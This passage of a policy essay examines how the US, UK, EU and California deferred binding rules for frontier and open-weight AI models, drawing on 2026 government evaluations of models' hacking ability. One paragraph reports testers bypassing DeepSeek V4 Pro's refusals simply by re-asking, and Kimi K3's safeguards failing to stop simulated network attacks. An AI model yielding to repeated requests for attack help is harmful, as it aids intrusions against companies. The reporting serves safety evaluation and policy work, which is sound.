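| Threshold | Set a value for each indicator | None found for open-weight models |
| Monitor | Hire experts and get access to models | A small federal testing centre |
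| Decision-maker | Name one | None found for open-weight models |
| Response | Work out the legal powers | Export controls, which the government used on closed models |
| Date | Choose one | None found |

An agency may be keeping a risk list or a set of thresholds private, and the hacking thresholds in the August 2026 testing framework are classified. But the public and the developers of open models can't use a private list to plan.

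The government applied export controls, which NTIA had suggested for open weights, to models whose weights were closed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The episode shows that the government can act abruptly. With an open-weight model, it would have had to act before publication, because afterwards the developer can't disable the model. Khawam argues that export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

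### Measuring the runway

Governments measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier, more or less as NTIA had asked. CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The centre used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

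The evaluation also shows why the government needs its own figures. DeepSeek's published results made its model look about as good as American models released two months earlier. The centre committed to its tests in advance, including some that nobody outside had seen, and found a gap of about eight months.

But this was a gap between China and the United States, while NTIA had asked about the gap between open and closed models. The two gaps are similar in practice, since the leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are mostly open. The nearest match to NTIA's indicator is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compared open and closed models directly, though only on hacking. It used 70 short tasks and a set of attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network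 that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| British internal tests of hacking, 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | Not published | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| US tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
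| British short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| British short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| British simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In hacking, open models' lag behind closed ones seems to have shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The closed models in the comparison date from before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. These figures can't be used to predict how quickly open models will repeat those jumps.

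Even a small change in the runway considerably changes where a trigger's threshold should be set. In the earlier example, a government needed 17 months to respond and the indicator doubled every 4 months. A runway of 6 to 10 months put the threshold at 15 to 30 percent of the danger level, while a runway of 4 to 7 months puts it at about 11 to 18 percent. A threshold set in 2025 and left unchanged would now trigger a response too late.

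The gap also varies widely between fields, so the overall figure can mislead. In the American tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32 percent of the hacking challenges, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, which consists of expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74 percent against GPT-5.5's 79 percent, and slightly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6. FrontierScience tests scientific reasoning, and a high score doesn't mean that a model can guide someone through making a weapon. Still, NTIA's only worked example was about weapons, and the eight-month average probably overstates how long open-weight models take to catch up in the science behind them.

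### Whether the dangers came closer

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models. On a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the flaws.

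But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier, had reached only step 11 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker can try more than once, and at a true rate of 10 percent, ten attempts give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a run of this length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path its designers had put there for the attacker to find.

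The open models' safeguards did little to reduce the risk. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused the British institute's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In the Kimi K3 tests, the American closed models ran with their safeguards off, but paying customers get them with safeguards on. A comparison of raw ability therefore understates the marginal risk of the open model, because a criminal choosing between the two would get the closed one with its safeguards on.

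The evidence on biological weapons is much less clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A month before that release, OpenAI had begun treating a model as highly capable in biology as a precaution. Anyone can now download a model of roughly that general ability and remove its safeguards. But the laboratory trial with 153 novices used models from the same period and found no significant benefit. Those results came out in February 2026, about two months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. NTIA had hoped to get evidence from closed models in this way, before an open model caught up. But the result was ambiguous, and there was no threshold for deciding how to respond.

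Some of the harms NTIA discussed had begun before it wrote the report. People were already using open models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. These models were far too small to count as dual-use foundation models, so a trigger for the largest models would not have covered them.

The most important change may be who publishes the weights. In 2024 one argument for restriction was that rival states could build on American models. By mid-2026 the open-weight models that worried the testers most were Chinese, and American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing. The British and American institutes released their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. If those results had crossed a threshold, the US government could have told American platforms not to host the model, but it couldn't have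 prevented the release. NTIA meant to preserve the option of restricting open weights later, but that option lost much of its usefulness without being exercised.

### The exemption of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 White House officials met AI companies to go through the new voluntary framework for testing models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither of those terms clearly. It also contains a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Several officials would take part in each review, with no single office in charge.

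The exemption for open-weight models makes more sense tactically than in principle. A review before release is most useful when the release can't be undone, but the framework applied it only to models that a developer can withdraw. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, note that open models didn't yet match the best American ones, so a small testing programme might reasonably start with the stronger models. The framework also relies on companies that want the government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

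Others saw the exemption as a political choice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to Biden, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. No public evidence shows that the meeting affected the exemption.

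The exemption was already in doubt when companies heard about it. Mitchell reported that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

That condition is the nearest thing to a trigger for open-weight models in any account of the government's plans, but it has a serious flaw because the frontier moves. Suppose the best closed models gain 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best open model stays six months, or 8.3 points, behind. In a year, the best open model will be 8.3 points above today's frontier but still 8.3 points below the new one. If "frontier-level" means matching the best model of the day, open models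 may never qualify, even after they pass the level at which the government thought closed models dangerous enough to review. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability, such as completing a particular simulated attack in half of all attempts, would avoid this problem.

Officials may have chosen something better, but outsiders can't check an unpublished framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition from the left and the right that wanted it published, and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. These developers would most need to know what "frontier-level" means, since they can't correct a mistake after release. News searches up to early December 2026 found no decision on the exemption.

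The government had also made little use of its other options for dealing with Chinese open models. In 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies named on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the department had not done so by mid-October. That debate was mostly about distillation (training one model on another's output), which American companies regard as theft, and had little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

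### The missing link to 2024

No official decision from 2026 is known to refer back to NTIA's indicators. The American evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 don't mention NTIA's report, although both supply the kind of evidence NTIA called for. Press accounts of the exemption don't mention the report either. The framework might, but its text is secret.

Officials presented the exemption twelve days after their own testing centre had helped to show that a model about to become downloadable could sometimes carry out a network attack from start to finish. Britain's estimate of a 4-to-7-month runway was also public by then. NTIA had asked for figures like these to be compared with a threshold. Without the threshold, Kimi K3 could accurately be described as both "well behind the frontier" and "able to attack a small company unaided", and an official could choose whichever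 description suited the policy.

Monitoring was therefore the part of NTIA's plan that lasted best, partly because the testing centre also had the job of tracking Chinese competition. But good monitoring can't make up for a weak response. If the centre spots a danger 90 percent of the time and the government acts in time in only 20 percent of those cases, the chance of a timely response is 18 percent, far below the roughly 45 percent at which deferring became worthwhile in the earlier example.

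### The case for the 2024 decision

None of this shows that NTIA should have recommended a restriction. Open-weight models have brought benefits, and the British institute lists several despite its concerns about the models. Users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to a particular job, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of the institute's own. The models can also be cheap. A 100-million-token run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and legitimate businesses get the same low prices.

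An American restriction in 2024 would have put these benefits at risk for an uncertain gain. It would have covered Meta and other domestic developers but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, and NTIA had warned that foreign releases could make it ineffective. Supporters of restriction can plausibly reply that Chinese developers might have progressed more slowly without American open models to learn from, though this effect is hard to measure. Given what anyone knew in July 2024, waiting was defensible.

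Later governments were also entitled to choose differently. Trump campaigned against Biden's approach to AI and won, and an agency's advice to one president shouldn't bind the next. An administration that thinks the benefits of open models outweigh even a fairly serious hacking risk can reasonably promote them. The Trump administration could have promoted them and still used NTIA's indicators, by publishing a high threshold and explaining why Kimi K3 fell short of it. That would have committed the government to very little, and developers, critics and the next administration would have known what it considered too dangerous to release.

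## Deferred AI rules in the UK, the EU and California

In 2024, Britain and California put off binding rules for the most capable AI models, and in 2026 the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act. The three governments structured their deferrals differently, and only California's led quickly to new duties for developers of the most capable models.

| Deferral | Condition for acting | Monitor | Date | Outcome |
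|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2024 | Five tests, all left to ministers' judgement | AI Safety Institute | A policy update by the end of 2024 | No government AI bill in the programme of May 2026 |
| EU, proposed November 2025 | Technical standards or other help with compliance are ready | European Commission | December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest | Lawmakers dropped the condition and kept the dates |
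| California, September 2024 | None; the governor asked experts for advice | The expert group | None, apart from the yearly legislative calendar | A new law on 29 September 2025 |

### Britain's five tests

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, which would apply five general principles in their own fields. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to the consultation on that plan, conceded that the plan didn't suit highly capable general-purpose models, because no single regulator covered them and existing law mostly applied to the businesses that used a model, not the company that had trained it. The government expected that every country would eventually need legislation, but would pass its own only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

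It then set out what that meant. The government would consider binding measures only if

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.

Before actually legislating, it would also need to be confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce the risk "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

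None of the five tests has a numerical threshold, and a minister who doubted that any one of them was met could decline to act. The second and fifth are also odd conditions for a trigger because they concern the government's own knowledge of remedies. If a model became far more dangerous, the tests would still not be met if officials hadn't worked out how to respond. Requiring this knowledge is a decent way to avoid passing a bad law, but it also means that slow policy work can justify further delay.

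The third test comes closest to being checkable by an outsider. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the technology secretary asked seven companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. One was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from which the company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The British tests didn't specify who would decide whether this undermined confidence in voluntary measures. Someone could fairly argue that it did, or that it didn't, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

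The UK government proposed "dynamic thresholds" to determine which developers a future law would cover. These scope thresholds would have combined training compute with tests of what a model could do in risky areas. The government left for later the questions it would have had to answer to set a trigger: when to intervene, whether certain capabilities should lead to controls on open release, and at what stage a pause in development might be necessary. It promised to consult experts that summer, publish discussion papers and report on its thinking by the end of 2024.

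The monitor, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), was the strongest part of the plan. The government described it as an early-warning system that would inform government decisions but would not be a regulator. If the institute found a dangerous capability, it would talk to the developer and the relevant parts of government. The institute has survived and grown, but it still has no threshold to compare its results with.

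Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech, the annual list of laws a British government plans to pass, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). But the accompanying notes listed no AI bill, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding would follow within a year.

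The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) calls AI legislation "conspicuously absent". Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) counts 37 planned bills and finds no mention of further AI regulation among them. The closest is a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses can test new products. A government can add bills during a session, so the speech is strong but not conclusive evidence that no AI bill existed in December.

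Labour's promise was better than the five tests in one way, because it had no conditions to argue about. But it set no binding date and did not use the tests. So when the promised law did not appear in 2026, ministers didn't have to explain whether voluntary measures were now working, existing powers were now sufficient, or they had changed their minds.

### The EU's reviews and its power to move the line

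The EU legislated first and gave itself several ways to revisit its rules. One is a yearly review of the AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, which has contributed to one new restriction. Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems whose providers haven't taken reasonable precautions against such output.

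The preamble to the regulation cites the duty of yearly review and the widespread use of "nudification" apps. The scheduled review probably didn't start the process, though, because the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The review clause made it easier to argue that the list of banned practices was never meant to be final. But lawmakers acted only once the harm was common, whereas a trigger is supposed to prompt action before then.

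Article 51(3) separately lets the Commission change the Act's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made it outdated. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. Either body can block the measure within three months or extend that period by another three. Changing the threshold therefore takes three to six months after the Commission adopts a text, which is quick compared with amending the Act.

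The 2026 regulation kept this power, which runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. But the Commission does not have to use it, because the Act lets the Commission decide when a change is necessary.

The Commission can also classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This is probably the closest thing to a trigger in the Act's rules on general-purpose models, because it has an outside monitor, a named decision-maker and duties that already exist in law. But the Act sets no threshold at which the panel must issue a warning and no deadline for the Commission to respond.

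### Why the EU chose fixed dates

The EU's most explicit experiment with a conditional rule concerned high-risk AI systems. These include AI used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, which the Act lists in Annex III, and AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, which fall under Annex I. Providers' duties, which cover matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

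By late 2025 the preparations were behind schedule. Companies were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, which turn a law's general requirements into technical specifications, but these weren't ready. Several countries hadn't named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) therefore proposed to start the duties only after the Commission had formally confirmed that adequate support was available. The Annex III duties would begin 6 months after that decision, and the Annex I duties 12 months after it. If no decision came, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

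This conditional commitment had nearly all its parts. The indicator was the availability of standards, common specifications or guidelines. The Commission was both monitor and decision-maker, the response was automatic, and the final dates ensured that the rules would eventually apply even if the Commission made no decision. The threshold was weak because the proposal didn't define "adequate". The Commission would also have been judging its own work, because it writes the guidelines. The condition concerned whether companies could comply, not how dangerous the systems were.

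*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that businesses disagreed about how to set the start date. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the rules to start only once standards and official guidance were available. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby, preferred fixed deadlines and suggested the two dates the Commission had offered as a backstop. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay.

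On 13 March 2026 the Council chose fixed dates, and Parliament did the same on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows the Commission's conditional wording in one column and "deleted" beside most of it in the other. The reason was "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final regulation also cites legal certainty as a reason for the Commission to finish its support measures on time.

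The fixed dates made good sense because the condition had become of little use. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Even if the Commission had confirmed that day that everything was ready, the Annex III duties would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months before the fixed date. The Annex I duties could have begun at most about a year before theirs. If the Commission had decided after 2 June 2027, the condition would have made no difference to Annex III. Meanwhile, companies would have had to plan for a start date that might arrive at six months' notice. Companies also help write the standards, so the condition would have given some of them a reason to work slowly.

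The fixed dates are also vulnerable, because lawmakers have already moved a deadline once and will face the same choice in 2027 if the standards are late again. The regulation's preamble says only that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time, and a preamble creates no duty on its own. The delay also has lasting effects, because a high-risk system whose type was on the market before the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Delaying the Annex III duties by 16 months therefore increases the number of products that may never have to meet them.

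The European Commission didn't prepare an impact assessment, saying that its amendments were "technical in nature" and offered no policy options worth comparing. That looks wrong in hindsight, because Parliament and the Council found another option within four months and adopted it. An assessment could have estimated when the standards would be ready, which was the main information needed to choose between a condition and a date.

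The EU's old deadline forced a decision. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, explains that lawmakers gave this part of the package the "utmost priority" because the duties were about to start. They adopted the regulation less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, and it came into force six days before the deadline. If they had done nothing, rules that most of them thought unworkable would have taken effect. Britain's end-of-2024 date had no comparable effect, because nothing happened if the government missed it.

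### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down fully, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

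Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, but he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

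The veto set no condition for trying again. Newsom instead announced the same day that he had asked a group of experts to help the state develop workable safeguards. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley came to lead the group. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

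The experts took a broader view of evidence than the veto had implied. They argued that good evidence includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already occurred. They compared AI to tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known about dangers long before the public did, and concluded that the state should start by requiring disclosure. They also noted that the evidence on weapons risks had grown since their March draft.

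They thought a developer's size was generally a poor basis for thresholds that decide whom to regulate. They considered compute the best of the available cost measures, but thought it worked better in combination with others. They took no position on any particular bill.

Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill, in January 2025, before the experts had made their recommendations. It soon covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and in July he added transparency rules that followed the recommendations. The legislature passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after the veto.

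| Subject | SB 1047 | Expert report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million | Compute, preferably with other measures | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write it, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Disclose safety practices | Publish it and follow it |
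| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; full shutdown ability | No such recommendation | Dropped |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Third-party assessment | No audit duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A reporting system | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them | Protected |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency changes them by regulation | Keep a way to revise them | A state department recommends changes |

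SB 53 therefore reused most of the earlier work on information and dropped nearly everything that could have stopped a model. In Casper and colleagues' terms, it kept the process regulation and left out the substantive regulation. Its penalties are also lighter, with fines capped at $1 million per violation. For serious violations, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for repeat violations. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million.

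The duty to recommend new definitions works as a review clause. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this.

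SB 53's compute threshold is an obvious problem for the first recommendations to address. The law requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and as algorithms improve, a very capable model could fall below that threshold. The department can't change the threshold itself. If it recommended a change in January 2027 and the legislature passed one that September, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. The European Commission could make a similar change in about six months, as could the agency that SB 1047 would have put in charge.

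### What made California quicker

Assigning the follow-up work to named people helped in California. Newsom had picked the experts himself, so when they recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reports, vetoing a bill that contained all three would have been awkward for him. Britain's government also promised to consult experts, but didn't assign anyone in particular to write its next policy. Naming an author doesn't guarantee further action, though. NTIA wrote the American report on open-weight models under a presidential order with a deadline and delivered it, but there was little follow-up on its thresholds.

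No one in power wanted to turn NTIA's report into rules, but California had Wiener. He had written the first bill, was still in office, and already had a second bill moving through the legislature when the experts finished. A sponsor matters mainly if he can assemble a majority. In Britain, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI authority, but they had no government support.

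California's deadline came from the legislative calendar. A bill that missed the September cut-off would have had to wait until 2026, so Wiener had only three months to use the final report. It also helped that the US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, about a week before Wiener announced his transparency amendments.

There is strong evidence for the rival explanation, that SB 53 passed because it required less than SB 1047. Newsom's main public objection to SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models. He signed SB 53 even though it kept the same compute threshold and put its heaviest duties on the richest developers. The July version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Leading developers were already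 publishing safety frameworks, so the law required little extra work from them. In Newsom's defence, a crude threshold does less damage when it determines who must publish a document than who may release a model.

But lighter demands can't fully explain which rules passed. Labour's plan in Britain to make existing voluntary agreements binding would have required little more of companies than SB 53 did, yet it never became law. The EU's regulation eased the burden on industry and passed quickly, but it also had a legal deadline behind it. Most plausibly, the lighter duties won Newsom's signature, while Wiener and the calendar explain why he had a bill to sign in 2025. Three cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, especially since Britain also changed governments and California didn't.

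California also acted quickly, but on a different question from the one it had deferred. SB 1047 would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has no such rule and no trigger for introducing one. The state's Office of Emergency Services now receives incident reports and summaries of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal models. These may well show that a stronger law is needed, but the legislature hasn't said what findings would lead it to reconsider.

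## Why deferred decisions restart, and how to check that one will not

Governments and companies eventually return to many of the questions they defer. A deferred decision restarts when they reopen the question without using the earlier decision's indicators, thresholds or evidence. Reviewers can check for this by listing those items and looking for each in the new decision. If none appears, the decision has restarted. A footnote that mentions the old report shouldn't count. The new decision should give the indicator's current value or explain why that value no longer matters.

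A government can reject its old policy without restarting the decision. Suppose the threshold is 50 breached test networks and a model breaches 58. A minister could publicly overrule the earlier decision by writing that the model has crossed the threshold but the test networks were unrealistically easy. Appointing a panel to study whether AI can hack companies would instead restart the decision.

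By this test, the US decision on open-weight models and the British deferral both restarted. No known American decision from 2026 refers to NTIA's indicators, though the secret testing framework might, and Labour did not use the Conservatives' five tests in its plans for an AI law. Anthropic, the EU and California changed their earlier decisions a good deal but worked from them. For example, Anthropic's new research threshold had previously been its working definition of the next level up.

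Public debate over open-weight models has also returned to questions raised earlier. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) said in September that the question of what the US government should do about these models had received "surprisingly little attention", although NTIA had collected 332 comments on it in its 2024 study. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asked in November what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. NTIA had partly answered those questions by listing possible restrictions. In December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*), but NTIA had already weighed the models' benefits.

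Repeating the work takes time that a government may not have. NTIA's study took nine months. In the earlier example of a 17-month response, the trigger had to fire 11 months early, at 15 percent of the danger level. If officials must first repeat a nine-month study, it has to fire 20 months early. At one doubling every 4 months, 20 months is five doublings, so the threshold would be 1/32, or about 3 percent, of the danger level, and few people would take an alarm that early seriously.

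### Testing the causes

Both restarts followed a change of government, and none of the other three cases involved one, so a new coalition may partly explain them. A newly elected government in New Zealand ended two carbon-reduction programmes mainly because of political ideology, though cost and inefficiency may have played a part. Britain has a long record of such changes. The Institute for Government's *All Change* counts 28 major laws on further education in 30 years, under 48 secretaries of state, and three industrial strategies in a decade. But a new coalition explains a new policy better than it explains unused measurements. Labour wanted stricter rules than the Conservatives, so evidence that the five tests were met would have helped its case.

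Whether a decision had an owner explains the five cases equally well. NTIA still had staff after the 2024 election, but nobody had told it to return to the question, and no named person in Britain had the job of applying the five tests. Anthropic's leadership, the European Commission and California's Senator Wiener all had a reason to keep working on their decisions. The American and British testing institutes help separate the two explanations, because each had staff and a job of its own and kept testing after the government that created it lost power. Work with an owner can evidently survive an election, although testing may also have survived because it is less controversial than restriction.

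Research on how governments forget supports the emphasis on owners. Alastair Stark of the University of Queensland studied what became of the lessons from four public inquiries, into floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Australia and the SARS outbreak in Ontario. The study included 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public-sector leaders, according to *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). Interviewees most often blamed staff turnover and reorganisation for the loss of memory. Memory was weakest in central agencies, where ambitious officials move on quickly, and strongest in expert agencies, where specialists stay and regard remembering as part of the job.

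Stark's interviewees also said that agencies lost reforms they couldn't fit into complicated existing law, that some forgetting was deliberate, and that it helped to have people who could explain why things were done a certain way. Stark had no comparison group of inquiries that everyone remembered. His cases probably understate the problem for AI, because each followed a disaster and a formal inquiry, while a deferral leaves only a document about something that hasn't happened.

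The loss of a mandate partly explains the American restart, but it doesn't explain the British one. When President Trump revoked Biden's order, NTIA lost the definition and the reporting rules it had relied on. The revocation was somewhat unusual, because later presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the non-ceremonial executive orders signed between 1937 and January 2021. They revoked 21 percent of the orders that directly moved, released or set aside government property or staff, and 30 percent of the rest, which include orders that only ask for recommendations.

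Duties set by statute last longer. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that when Congress closes an agency, it usually transfers the functions to another one. For instance, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. No statute required NTIA's monitoring plan, so nobody had to reassign it.

The US, Britain and California all lacked fixed thresholds, yet California reused much of its earlier work. A missing threshold probably makes a restart easier rather than causing it. Anthropic had to explain in public why it was changing its thresholds because it had written them down, while American officials had set none and so had no such change to explain.

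Evidence can also arrive too late, or in a form that doesn't help anyone decide. *Towards a regulatory cycle?* (van Golen and van Voorst, 2016) measured how often the European Commission uses its own earlier work when it returns to a law. It covered 309 evaluations of existing laws from 2000 to 2014 and 225 impact assessments for changes to laws from 2003 to 2014. Only 33 of the impact assessments (15 percent) used an evaluation of how a law had worked. Only 10 of the evaluations (3 percent) used an impact assessment. Using one would have let officials check whether its predictions had come true.

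An impact assessment could use only evaluations that were ready before work on the assessment began. Timing partly explains the American restart. The joint results on Kimi K3 came out only twelve days before officials presented the exemption for open-weight models, but the testing centre had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The larger obstacle was that an official can't tell what to do about an eight-month gap unless somebody has said how short a gap is too short.

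In almost every case, people have reopened the question of who bears the burden of proof. NTIA put it on supporters of restriction, Newsom asked in his veto for evidence that his experts then defined more broadly, and Anthropic found that others had never accepted its cautious reading of unclear results. Since this happened both in decisions that restarted and in decisions that didn't, it probably prolongs decisions more than it restarts them.

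The shift in the feared harm is a weaker explanation for the restarts than it seems. NTIA's worked example was about weapons, while the tests that caused most concern in 2026 were about hacking, and a laboratory trial with novices provides no evidence about an attack on a company network. But NTIA had asked for a list of many risks, and its runway indicator works for any capability. Britain's five tests didn't depend on a particular harm, and Labour still didn't use them.

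### How often governments review old rules

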